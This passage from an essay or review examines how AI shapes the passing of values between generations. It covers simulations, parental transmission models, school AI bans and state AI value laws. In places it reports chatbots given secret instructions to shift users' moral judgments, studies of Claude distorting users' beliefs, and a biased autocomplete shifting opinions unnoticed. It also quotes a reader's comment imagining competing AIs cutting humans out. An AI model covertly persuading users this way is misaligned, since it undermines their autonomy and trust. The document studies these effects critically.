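Personal assistants don't make people more alike in the way one shared AI does, because each assistant draws its user towards that user's own past. But when Tomašev and colleagues added a common set of principles written by the developer, distinct groups became more alike, even without strong social ties between them. The simulated people never die or have children, so the model is a guide to change within one generation at most.

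### A simulated debate and a year of real chats

Qiu and colleagues tested their idea in a simulation with 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum. Topics included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, agents consulted an "authority" and then restated their opinions. They believed the authority was an expert, but it was another copy of the same model and took its views from the group.

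On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps with an average near the middle. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some had switched sides completely.

This is partly due to the instructions, which required the agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex. The instructions also required the authority to choose one of the opinions already in the group. Nothing new happened in the simulated world that could have changed the agents' minds. The results show how heavy reliance on one summariser can eliminate disagreement, but they are weak evidence about how people would respond. A control group of agents that restated their opinions without consulting anyone would strengthen the evidence.

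Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year through a website offering access to ChatGPT. They used AI to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged these in a tree with related concepts close together, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. It ranges from 0, if all the concepts in users' messages are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated.

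They expected diversity to fall over the year, but the results were mixed. The diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, the less capable model. The diversity of all concepts together fell with both models. Diversity also tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise with use among light users, perhaps because light users were discovering more things to do with a chatbot.

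Their second prediction had more support. They expected the trend in diversity to turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements in the data. Results on the other measures were broadly similar for two of these. For the last GPT-3.5 update, most of the other measures showed no clear change, and one gave weak evidence of more diversity. The researchers also followed individual heavy users, adjusting for language, time and other factors. In this analysis, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

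Slow changes, such as new kinds of people joining the site, can't easily explain a sudden shift on the date of an update. But an update changes many things about a chatbot at once. If a new version declined more political questions or became better at writing code, people might raise a narrower range of moral topics with it, even if the developer had used no new human data. The analysis can't distinguish this effect from feedback.

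What people mention to a chatbot is also only a rough sign of what they value. A woman who stops asking about religion may have lost interest in it, settled her doubts or started asking her priest. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by running longer randomised experiments with their own users.

### Skills that spread and then stall

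Lost variety can also slow a group's progress. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a skill that each generation learns from the best performer in the last. Most learners fall short of their teacher, but results vary, and in a large group a few surpass the teacher and give the next generation someone better to copy. People can use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions, or as a substitute that does most of the work. The model assumes that both uses bring learners closer to the teacher and make their results more alike, and that substitution has the larger effect in both cases.

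An example with invented starting values shows the trade-off. A group of 1,000 learners has a typical shortfall of 5 and a spread of 1. Under reductions that Zhong and colleagues used, the complement cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while the substitute cuts both by half.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 below the teacher | 2.5 above the teacher |
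| Complement | 3.5 below | 3.1 above |
| Substitute | 2.2 below | 1.2 above |

The substitute spreads because the average person does best with it and people copy the habits of those who outperform them. Yet it halves the group's progress in each generation, because that progress depends on the best learner. In one of Zhong and colleagues' simulations, a population that adopted the complement overtook one that adopted the substitute after 18 generations.

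When everyone can copy everyone else, the substitute takes over completely. The complement can win only if people mostly copy members of their own group, which gives a group that uses it time to pull ahead before the substitute arrives. It won in one run with 85% of encounters reserved for people's own group, but across repeated runs it spread only when that figure exceeded about 90%.

Zhong and colleagues model skills rather than values. Skills can be scored, so people can tell whom to copy and agree on what counts as progress, but neither is true of a value such as deference to elders. The part of their model most likely to apply to values is that a society with a narrow range of them has fewer alternatives when its circumstances change.

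The model also assumes what effects AI has. Zhong and colleagues concede that AI might also speed up each round of learning, which would let a culture get very far before it stalled. In the model, AI only helps people imitate one another, whereas real AI systems also make discoveries.

### What people keep after the machine has gone

Two experiments led by the same research centre in Berlin tested whether people keep using a strategy that a machine has introduced, and got different results. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, in which 177 people were recruited to play a game in 1,600 chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous player's route through a small network and then had 15 seconds to enter a route. People tend to avoid routes that involve a large loss, even when a larger gain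 follows. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency.

The next person in those chains scored about 31 points more than people in all-human chains. The person after that scored perhaps 13 points more, though this could have been chance, and later players showed no benefit. Players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from an equally high-scoring human, although nobody told them which one they were watching. They seem to have disliked the large losses in the algorithm's routes rather than the machine itself, since they also copied fewer moves from humans whose routes involved large losses.

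The machines' strategy lasted much longer in the second experiment, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, which again rewarded players for accepting early losses. In nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it. In each later generation of the populations that started with machines, 30 to 50% of people could describe the strategy in writing, and therefore many understood what they were copying.

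The experiments differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. In the first, the algorithm was about as good as a person, and each player saw a single predecessor. In the second, the machines were much better than people. Players could choose among five predecessors after seeing their average scores, and they practised the chosen player's approach on four networks.

The later paper proposes three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help and could not pass on very complicated ones. In an accompanying simulation, machines had no lasting effect when learners chose at random whom to copy.

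Values often fail the third condition. A boy who overrules his grandfather gets no score, and he may not know for years whether he was right. If an AI promoted a value for one generation and then stopped, the value would probably fade, as the algorithm's routes did in the first experiment, because each generation would reshape it to suit its existing leanings.

But AI is unlikely to disappear after one generation. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated chains with algorithms scattered throughout, instead of just one near the start, the algorithms had a lasting effect on later players. A value could survive in the same way, even if no one held it firmly, as long as each generation heard it again from an AI. If developers also trained each new model on what those people wrote, the AI could keep promoting the value long after the developer who introduced that leaning had removed it.

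## Parents, communities and states that choose the AI

Some parents would like an AI that repeats the same value to each new generation. In the cases so far, the AI's leanings came from its developer, its training text or its users, but families, churches and governments can also choose or configure an AI to pass on values they already hold. Children would then inherit those values more faithfully, and drift within the group would slow.

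### What parents get for their effort

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models parents as putting effort and resources into passing on their values. These parents love their children but judge the children's lives by their own standards, which Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". They therefore want their children to share their values, and will spend time, choose a school or move house to bring that about.

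This effort succeeds with probability *d*. If it fails, the child copies a random member of society, and a share *q* of society holds the parents' value. The chance that the child keeps the value is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

If parents who believe in deferring to elders pass that value on to their son half the time, and he otherwise learns from a country where only 10% of people share it, he will hold it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If a general-purpose AI that endorses deference 2% of the time replaces society as his second source, the probability falls to 0.51. If the replacement is his community's own AI, which always endorses deference, the probability rises to 1.

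A general AI would therefore take little from minorities, because people outside the minority rarely voiced its values anyway, but an AI of their own could help them a great deal. Both figures are extremes, because no AI will replace everyone a boy meets outside his home. If the AI made up a fifth of his outside influences, his chance would be 54% with the general AI and 64% with the community's.

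### Why parents try harder when a value is rare

Teaching makes a difference only to a child who would not have picked up the value elsewhere. If *q* is the share of people who hold the value, the gain from extra effort is proportional to 1 − *q*, so parents whose value is shared by 10% of people gain nine times as much from it as parents whose value is shared by 90%. If both groups care equally, and the burden of effort rises with the square of *d*, the chance that teaching succeeds, then majority parents succeed about 6% of the time when minority parents succeed half the time.

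Only 55% of the minority's children keep the value, but about 9% of the majority's children pick it up from society, so the share of the population that holds it rises from 10% to 14% in one generation. Neither value disappears in the long run, and the balance between them depends on how much each group minds its children adopting the other value.

An AI changes the value of effort. The table uses the same cost curve as before, but the AI is now the only second source.

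| Second source | How often it voices the value | Child keeps it if parents' effort stays the same | Parents' success rate after they adjust | Child keeps it after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| General AI | 2% | 51% | 54% | 55% |
| Community AI, imperfect | 90% | 95% | 6% | 91% |
| Community AI, perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With a general AI, parents work harder and make up the loss, though the burden on them rises by about 19%. A researcher who looked only at the children would conclude that the AI had no effect. Less determined parents make up only part of the loss. If they initially succeeded 27% of the time, the share of children who keep the value would fall from 34% to 31%.

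A community AI has the opposite effect on parents. They can nearly stop teaching, which is convenient but makes them dependent on the AI. If the imperfect community AI shut down after parents had lost the habit of teaching, only 15% of the next generation would keep the value, far fewer than before anyone bought the AI.

Parents might not reduce their effort, however. Bisin and Verdier also describe a version in which a parent's lesson sticks only if somebody outside the home confirms it. Parents in a small minority then have little reason to try, and a value that starts out too rare dies out. An AI that always confirmed the lesson would give these parents a reason to try. With Bisin and Verdier's cost curve, it would raise the success rate of family teaching a hundredfold for a value that 10% of people hold. Whether a community AI reduces or increases parents' effort therefore depends on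 whether children believe their parents without outside support, which probably differs between values. For example, a child can see for himself that a grandfather deserves to be listened to, but he may need to hear from people outside the home before he believes in an afterlife.

AI could also make it easier for parents to teach their values themselves, for example by preparing lessons. If their costs fell by a fifth, minority parents would succeed 62.5% of the time and 66% of their children would keep the value. But majority parents can buy the same help, and if everyone's costs fall by the same proportion, the eventual balance between the two values does not change. Bisin and Verdier show that much of the effort is wasted whenever both groups teach actively, because only the difference between their success rates changes the share of people who hold each value. Two communities that bought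 AI tutors to counter each other could therefore both keep spending more without changing that share.

### Could a community seal off its children for good?

A much bleaker argument about where this leads assumes that several worse outcomes are avoided: AI stays under human control, power and money remain widely spread, and no government decides for everyone how far an AI may shield its users. In that scenario, AI still makes the outside world more frightening, because it produces media that are very hard to put down and is cheap enough to make manipulating ordinary people worthwhile. It also makes hiding from that world easy. Parents can order many absorbing novels that fit their beliefs, a mathematics tutor that never mentions evolution, and software that reads every message their child receives.

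Isolation used to keep children from getting good jobs, but that stops mattering if nobody has to work. On this view, most people would rather keep a belief central to their identity than follow an argument that might lead them to give it up. They will use AI, but will switch to a different one if it tells them their faith is mistaken. If medicine ends death from old age, the elders who made the rules never have to hand over to anyone younger, and the community could continue this way for a thousand years.

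So far there is little evidence that the outside world is dangerous enough to justify shutting it out, since the feed experiments moved attitudes only slightly. But parents act on their fears, and some are already afraid. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, point to American lawsuits over chatbots, in which the concerns include chatbots undermining parental authority and denigrating cultural or religious values.

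The tools for isolation are much cruder than the argument requires. According to Driscoll and colleagues, existing parental controls mostly control whether, when and where a child may use an AI. Google lets guardians switch Gemini on or off, while Apple and Microsoft let them block the AI features on a device. A child who is allowed access usually gets the same chatbot as everyone else, although OpenAI has announced age-appropriate rules for teenagers and alerts for parents. None of these measures lets parents choose what the chatbot says about a particular subject.

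A community could instead write its own instructions for a model, or train one. Getting the model to express the community's values every time is hard. Fewer than half of the personas that Atif and colleagues created clearly expressed the values they had been given. If a community's AI expressed its values only 45% of the time, the boy in the first example would keep his parents' value 72.5% of the time. Newer models probably do better, and a church would test its one AI more carefully than researchers can test many personas.

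Some communities will find it much easier than others to get an AI that reflects their culture faithfully. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States who often use AI. Letters to parents needed only small edits, but material on local culture came out vague, and teachers had to fill it in from their own knowledge. Teachers could not fix the output, however hard they worked, when the AI did not support a language, nobody had digitised the relevant traditions, or the company's filters blocked a topic. An English-speaking church with centuries of printed sermons can probably get a faithful AI, while a people whose elders teach their customs by word of mouth may have to make do with the general one, even if they care just as much about passing on their culture.

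Nobody can yet test how much isolation would disadvantage people in a world without work, because most people still need jobs. But even with a guaranteed income, a young woman in a small enclave would still have few men to choose from if she wanted to marry.

We also don't know how many parents would want a sealed community. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen invented exchanges with a chatbot, including one in which a child asks whether it's all right to climb on the roof to see the stars. The parents wanted the chatbot to give answers that fitted their family's values, explain its refusals, and send the child to a person when that would help more. Most wanted an alert when a sensitive subject came up. Parents who want this kind of help with raising a child may not want to shut out the outside world. But 24 interviews are too few to show how common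 it is to want a sealed community, and the argument holds even if only a minority of parents do.

### Keeping teenagers away from other sources

Most importantly, parents could keep adolescents from hearing anyone outside a circle the parents choose. In the "Do not talk to strangers" version of Bisin and Verdier's model, parents both teach their child and choose a restricted circle of neighbours, peers and teachers. Suppose the teaching works 60% of the time and everyone in the circle, including its AI, holds the parents' value. If children who reject the teaching then look to society at large, 64% of all children keep the value. If those who reject it can only turn to the circle, 100% of all children keep it. An AI that holds the parents' value is therefore not enough to ensure that children keep it if they can look outside the circle.

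At present, children usually get around their parents' choice of AI. Driscoll and colleagues cite research in which children regularly bypassed restrictions on phones and websites. More than half of the Australian parents whose children had used an AI companion did not know about it. Adolescents looked beyond their families long before phones existed. Aka teenagers, for example, learned a great deal from unrelated adults.

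These findings come from ordinary families, but a determined community would be different. A child who wants an unfiltered phone can generally borrow one from a friend, but not if every friend's parents use the same filter. Software that reads all of a child's messages would also catch far more than a parent who checks the phone once a week. Future controls may therefore be harder to evade than today's.

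Even small losses add up over generations, however. Suppose a child has a 5% chance each year, between the ages of 10 and 18, of finding a lasting source outside the community, and that half of those who find one eventually leave. The community would lose about 17% of each generation. If couples had two children each, it would shrink to a sixth of its size in ten generations. To keep even 70% of its members for a thousand years, which is more than thirty generations, it could lose only about 1% of its children each generation. No evidence suggests that any community can keep its losses that low.

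But a community can survive without keeping all its young people. If the same community had four children per couple, it would grow by about two thirds each generation even while losing a sixth of its young people. Bisin and Verdier likewise find that a value gains a larger share of the population when the people who hold it have more children. AI therefore seems likely to help some strict communities keep more of their children, but much less likely to let them keep all of them.

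An AI could also keep teaching the elders' values after they die. If a community owned a copy of an AI and never changed it, its teaching would stay as strict as on the first day. In the weighted-source model, a source that never moves pulls every generation towards the same point. A community that rented its AI from a company would not have this advantage, because the next update might change the AI's leanings. Even with an unchanging AI, the adults could come to find it old-fashioned and replace it.

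### Schools that said no

Parents can allow or block AI at home, and school systems have made the same choice on a much larger scale. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' direct use of generative AI from preschool to eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it affects nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the total. The city also barred companion chatbots in every grade. High schools may run five approved pilots with up to 50,000 students in total. There are exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners.

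Los Angeles went further on the same day and paused generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The decision surprised even district officials. Software now blocks the tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

Neither Los Angeles nor New York has had a consistent policy on AI in schools. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but by that August New York had reversed its ban and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In March 2024, Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). New York proposed in March 2026 to leave most decisions about student use to individual teachers, then dropped the plan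 after parents objected. A school system that reverses its policy every year or two is not a steady influence on its students, and a child who started school in Los Angeles in 2022 has already lived under several policies.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended these limits by arguing that children need teachers and human connection and should struggle with hard problems themselves. The cities were not trying to protect particular values, but New York's limits have still affected inheritance. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, people are again the second source during school hours, in place of an AI. For a child from a small minority, the teachers and classmates may share the family's values no more than the AI did.

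The bans probably have little effect on values. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, notes that students can still use chatbots on their own devices, and a child who wants to know whether to forgive her father is more likely to ask at home than in class. Even the permitted pilots involve little AI use. Students in the close-reading pilot, for example, get about 15 minutes a week. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but had little hard data on how much AI schools had been using, so the size of the change is unknown. The bans could still serve as natural experiments.

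AI also reaches students through their teachers. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out New York's policy, which allows staff to plan lessons with AI but not to grade students with it. A teacher who asks a model for a lesson on family life gets its usual assumptions about families and may not notice them. The teachers Xiao and colleagues interviewed did correct problems like this, but they used AI frequently and had agreed to talk about it. A teacher with five classes to prepare might print the lesson unchanged. New York's advisory coalition is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

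### Governments that write values into law

China and Russia now require some AI systems to conform to particular values, rather than only allowing or blocking AI. China's rules on companions and other human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not generate content that violates "socialist core values", and that their training data must also comply with those values. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. Younger children need a guardian's consent for any other companion, and parents must be able to see summaries of use and block particular characters.

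Chinese parents can choose an AI character only within limits the state sets. A father can remove one who mocks old men, but he can't replace it with one that preaches against the state's values. The rules also forbid companions to cater excessively to users or to foster emotional dependence. If regulators enforced this, Chinese companions would echo their users less than companions elsewhere do, and would do less to help people hold on to unusual views. The fines are small for a big company, at most about $30,000, but regulators can also order a service to stop. The rules don't cover AI tutors, which fall under China's broader 2023 regulation of generative AI.

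Russia's AI law, adopted on 26 July 2026, creates two categories of approved domestic model, "sovereign" and "national". SEAMLESS Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) says that both must comply with "traditional spiritual and moral values", and that the government will list the sectors where only approved models are allowed. Developers' duties begin on 1 March 2027, and the authorities have not yet set any penalties. The passage on traditional values drew questions when the bill was in draft, but Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that it stayed in the final version. If the government lists education, a whole generation could learn from AI systems that have passed the same test, but the law will hardly affect children if the list covers only banking and energy.

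The United States has taken a narrower approach, through government purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum of 11 December 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The memorandum doesn't apply to chatbots sold to the public, and it lapses after two years unless the government extends it. It could still influence those chatbots, because a company may not want to maintain separate models for the government and the public. But the rule for developers covers only what they encode on purpose. The individualism that Jeripity Venkata found in chatbots' advice may be unintended, and a developer could comply without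 removing it.

Writing a value into a rule is also easier than getting children to adopt it. Even China's compulsory politics textbook, which changed students' opinions of officials, did not change their general trust in people. An AI companion gets more of a teenager's attention than a textbook does, but the teenager can close it when it starts to lecture. And parents who dislike what the state's AI teaches have the same reason as any other minority to work harder to pass on their own values at home.

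## When a change in values counts as a distortion

Parents who stop a chatbot from contradicting the family's faith, and legislators who require AI models to respect traditional values, believe they are protecting children from distorted values. Their opponents often think these restrictions themselves distort children's values. Researchers can observe value drift without settling who is right, but to call it a distortion, they need a standard for what should have happened instead.

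People often call a change in values a distortion without stating their standard. Teng and colleagues call the adoption of moral values from AI "an alarming societal development". Their chatbot had secret instructions to change people's minds, and it made some judgments stricter and others more lenient. Since the changes went both ways, their alarm must be about the secret persuasion rather than the direction of change.

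A change in values might be a distortion because it makes people unlike the previous generation, because they would reject it on informed reflection, because it came about unfairly, or because it leaves them less able to survive or flourish. Four cases help to compare these standards. The first is the abolition of slavery. In the second, an AI tutor argues a nine-year-old out of her belief that children who stammer are stupid. In the third, a man who talks to an AI companion every evening comes to value solitude above company. In the fourth, a population becomes more tolerant of religious minorities because a popular autocomplete favours tolerant phrases. This last case is invented, but it resembles the experiments in which biased suggestions shifted writers' opinions.

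| Case | Likeness to the previous generation | Informed reflection | Fair process | Survival or flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Distortion | No distortion | Disputed, because it sometimes took a war | No distortion if flourishing counts; unclear if only survival does |
| Tutor and prejudice | Distortion if her parents share the prejudice | No distortion | No distortion if she could argue back | No distortion |
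| Companion and solitude | Distortion | Depends on what he would choose after time with friends | Depends on how the companion influenced him | Depends on how he lives |
| Autocomplete and tolerance | Distortion | Probably no distortion | Distortion | Probably no distortion |

### Likeness to the previous generation

People who care about something usually want it to outlast them. A couple who value honesty will hope their grandchildren are honest too. Some writers on AI alignment go further and hold that our deepest values are the ones we would never want to change, so only our ideas about how to serve them should change. Similarity between generations is also easy to check, because a survey can measure how far children's values have moved from their parents' without anyone having to decide which values are correct.

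Slaveholding societies passed on their acceptance of slavery for centuries. If any departure from inherited values counts as a distortion, then the generation that rejected slavery had distorted values. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if culture had frozen in 1500, when the sight of women voting would have horrified most people.

A defender of the standard could answer that this baseline leaves out enslaved people, who didn't need anyone to persuade them that they should be free, so abolition brought the law closer to values that many members of the previous generation already held. The defender could also compare only the deepest values. A slaveholder's son who turned against slavery because he took his father's Christianity seriously kept one of his father's values and gave up another.

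Both answers avoid counting abolition as a distortion, but only by deciding whose values count and which ones are deep. Measuring how similar two generations' values are doesn't help with either decision. It is more useful for spotting changes to investigate, since a large gap between generations is a good reason to find out what happened but isn't enough to show that anything went wrong.

### Endorsement on informed reflection

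Another approach is to let people judge their own values, provided they know the facts and have time to think. If the girl learns at twenty exactly how the tutor changed her mind, she will probably be glad it did.

Users' approval in the moment is a poor test of whether a change in their values is a distortion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some people who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted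 it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The solitary man's high rating of his companion is therefore weak evidence about whether his values were distorted. A better test is whether he would still prefer solitude after a summer with friends and without the companion, knowing how its maker profits from the evenings he spends with it.

But the man might answer differently before and after the change. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard have both written about this problem. People who become parents, for example, often acquire values that make parenthood seem worthwhile, which they couldn't fully appreciate beforehand. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge culture, so people whose values AI has changed may never feel that they have lost anything. If this influence on their preferences is enough to discredit their approval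 of the change, it also discredits our approval of abolition, because we judge abolition by values it helped to give us.

People can partly escape this circle by using evidence that doesn't depend on the change. Formerly enslaved people described what slavery had done to them, and the claims about race that slaveholders relied on were false. Both points could convince someone born before abolition. The solitary man could talk to people who have never used a companion and to others who have given one up.

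Reflection may not lead to a single answer, because a person could reach different conclusions depending on which books she read first and whom she talked to. If an AI chose the books, it would also influence the reflection that was supposed to check whether it had distorted her values.

### A fair process

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. Legitimacy depends on how the change came about, whether or not the new value is good. We judge elections similarly, since a voter can believe both that the better candidate won and that somebody rigged the count.

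Ammann's main test is how much people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. Someone who keeps going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something in jazz passes this test. Someone who learns to love jazz in a cult that drugs and manipulates its members fails it, although both end up with the same taste. A person whose video app keeps recommending jazz until he is obsessed is somewhere in between.

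The tutor passes if it gave the girl reasons she could check and left her free to disagree. The same change would have been much less fair if the tutor had praised her warmly whenever she agreed and turned cold when she didn't. The biased autocomplete fails because most users don't notice the slant.

Sharma and colleagues use a related idea, authenticity. They imagine someone who believes a forest matters and must decide whether to support a development that would clear it. If an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should come first, her judgment is no longer authentic. They don't treat all deference as a loss, because children appropriately defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to follow an authority.

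Critics can object that nobody directs their own upbringing. Parents teach by praise, repetition and disapproval long before a child can weigh reasons, and a four-year-old has few settled values to guide the process. If a fair change in values required self-direction from the start, nearly everyone's values would count as distorted. Abolition is also a difficult case for this requirement, because in the United States it took a civil war, and slaveholders didn't direct that change.

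But fairness can come in degrees. An upbringing may be fair enough to a small child if it leaves her able to meet other views and change her mind later, which is one reason a community that shuts out other views is more troubling than a strict one. The war changed the law by force but left slaveholders free to believe what they liked. Slavery had used far more force, and it had silenced enslaved people, who had the most at stake.

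The fairness of the process that changes people's values doesn't determine whether the new values are kind or cruel. The autocomplete's users now treat minorities better, and nudging them back towards intolerance would hurt people without making the original influence any fairer. It seems more accurate to judge the process and the value separately, and say that the users acquired a good value through a distorted process. The company should remove the slant and tell people about it, even though disclosure didn't reverse the shift in the real experiments. The process would matter even if everyone approved of the result, since a new owner could use the same tool to promote intolerance.

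### Survival and flourishing

Values guide what people do, so a value seems to have gone wrong if it reliably makes its holders miserable or eventually leaves no one who holds it, even if they chose it freely. For example, a man who chooses solitude may be well informed and content with his choice, but still have nobody to call when he falls ill.

Survival and flourishing can conflict. Slavery existed for thousands of years, so a standard based on survival alone gives no clear reason to prefer abolition. Monks who value solitude have no children, yet monasteries have lasted for centuries because new people join. A standard based on flourishing favors abolition more clearly, but it requires some agreement about what a good life is, and people with different values often disagree about that.

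One answer is to settle for a minimal account of flourishing. Most people can agree that hunger, violence and unwanted loneliness are bad, and that is enough to condemn the worst changes. Another answer is that survival matters whatever else people value, because a value can't persist unless somebody holds it. Hanson bases a much larger argument on this second point.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson calls change "drift" when selection doesn't keep it in check. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if its speed, its steering and the bends in the road are within certain limits.

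1. Humanity owes its success to cultural evolution. People copy one another reliably, and natural selection favours the people and groups with more useful habits.
2. This still works for habits that individuals can easily vary, such as business methods. It works badly for shared norms and status markers, because someone who departs from them alone faces pressure to conform. Those improve mainly when whole cultures compete.
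3. Competition between cultures keeps norms useful only if there are many cultures, if failing ones give way to others, and if neither the norms nor the surroundings change too fast.
4. All these conditions have become worse. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which war, famine and disease often destroyed. They have given way to a few hundred national cultures and then to one dominant culture among the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, people admire activists who change norms, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.
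5. Norms have therefore probably been drifting into forms that are bad for survival. Low fertility is the clearest sign, and rising mental illness and drug addiction may be others.
6. If this continues, population will fall and innovation will almost stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually replace today's dominant culture.

An invented example shows how much the third and fourth steps matter. Suppose each century 5% of healthy cultures pick up a harmful norm, and healthy neighbours replace 45% of the cultures that already have one. The share of cultures with a harmful norm settles at 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. If 20% pick one up and neighbours replace only 5%, the share settles at 80%. A single world culture would have no healthy neighbours to replace it.

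The last step depends on compound growth. A group of 500,000 that doubled every twenty years would pass eight billion in 280 years. But it would have to maintain its high birth rate and retain nearly all its children as members for fourteen doublings. Critics point out that such groups may well change as they grow, or lose liberal branches that have fewer children.

Hanson also suggests in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that modern values are harder to copy because they are more abstract. A child can copy a ritual exactly but has to infer "be authentic" from what other people do. The resulting errors would cancel out if everyone learned from different examples, but many people learn from the same films and historical events. A widely used chatbot could be another shared example, although it could also state an abstract value more clearly than a film does.

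### Directed change and the difference between adaptive and good

Much of the change that worries Hanson came from people pursuing their own goals. Singh's *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* argues that people keep the practices that seem to serve their goals, and that this is a major reason cultures look as they do. A woman who has two children instead of six may want an education, a career or more time with each child. If she would stand by her decision on reflection, it is hard to call her values distorted.

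Hanson can accept most of this, because his claim is that people's goals are a poor guide to what lets a culture last, not that change is random. But selection isn't the only way to correct a mistake. People who notice that their society has too few children can try to make parenthood easier without waiting for another culture to replace them. They may not succeed, and people don't notice every harmful norm.

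A deeper objection is that a value can be adaptive without being good. Hanson lists a return of poverty, war and disease among the things that could restore selection, while acknowledging the terrible harm they would cause. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values as a reason to doubt them. If such arguments work, the fact that selection favoured a value is no evidence that it is correct, and may even be a reason to doubt it.

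*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since if the Amish replace liberal societies, cultural selection has worked as it should and only people who like liberal societies have lost something. In a reply below the post, Hanson agrees that the point is to protect things we value in our own culture, and adds that the fall of a global culture like ours would probably cause wide destruction. His argument is therefore a warning to people who want their values to last, not a neutral test of which values are distorted. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic critique, finds the argument circular, because we want to save parts of our culture from natural selection, but resistance to natural selection is supposed to be what is killing our culture.

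According to the critique, the forecast of falling innovation is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, the economist who developed one of them, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson uses, thinks universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson thinks Boyd is wrong. AI weakens the forecast further, and Hanson accepts that human-level AI could keep innovation going while the population shrinks if it were cheap enough.

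### Could competition among AIs restore selection?

Hanson has also suggested that AI could help with drift. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* describes a future in which AIs, or computer copies of human brains, do most of the world's work and have their own cultures. Because owners could make new digital minds faster than the economy grew, wages would fall to subsistence level. Digital minds with unhelpful norms would then fail, as peasant communities with such norms once did, so selection would be strong again. Hanson is less sure about variety, because cheap communication would push these minds towards one culture, but different groups might handle the transition to AI differently.

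*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds the political condition that people must let markets control AIs. Most people don't want markets to control family life or education, but they might accept it for AIs. They wouldn't if they loved AIs enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to tie them to human values. Hanson therefore counts the loss of selection by market competition as a downside of efforts to keep AI aligned with human culture.

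A reader commenting on that post identifies the main weakness. "Adaptive" can mean that a culture spreads, that its members have more children, or that an AI earns more money and so gets copied more often. Competition among AIs would directly favour the last. It might produce AIs with excellent working habits and no interest in people, and it would not raise human birth rates. The reader thinks the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

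### Culture that no longer depends on people

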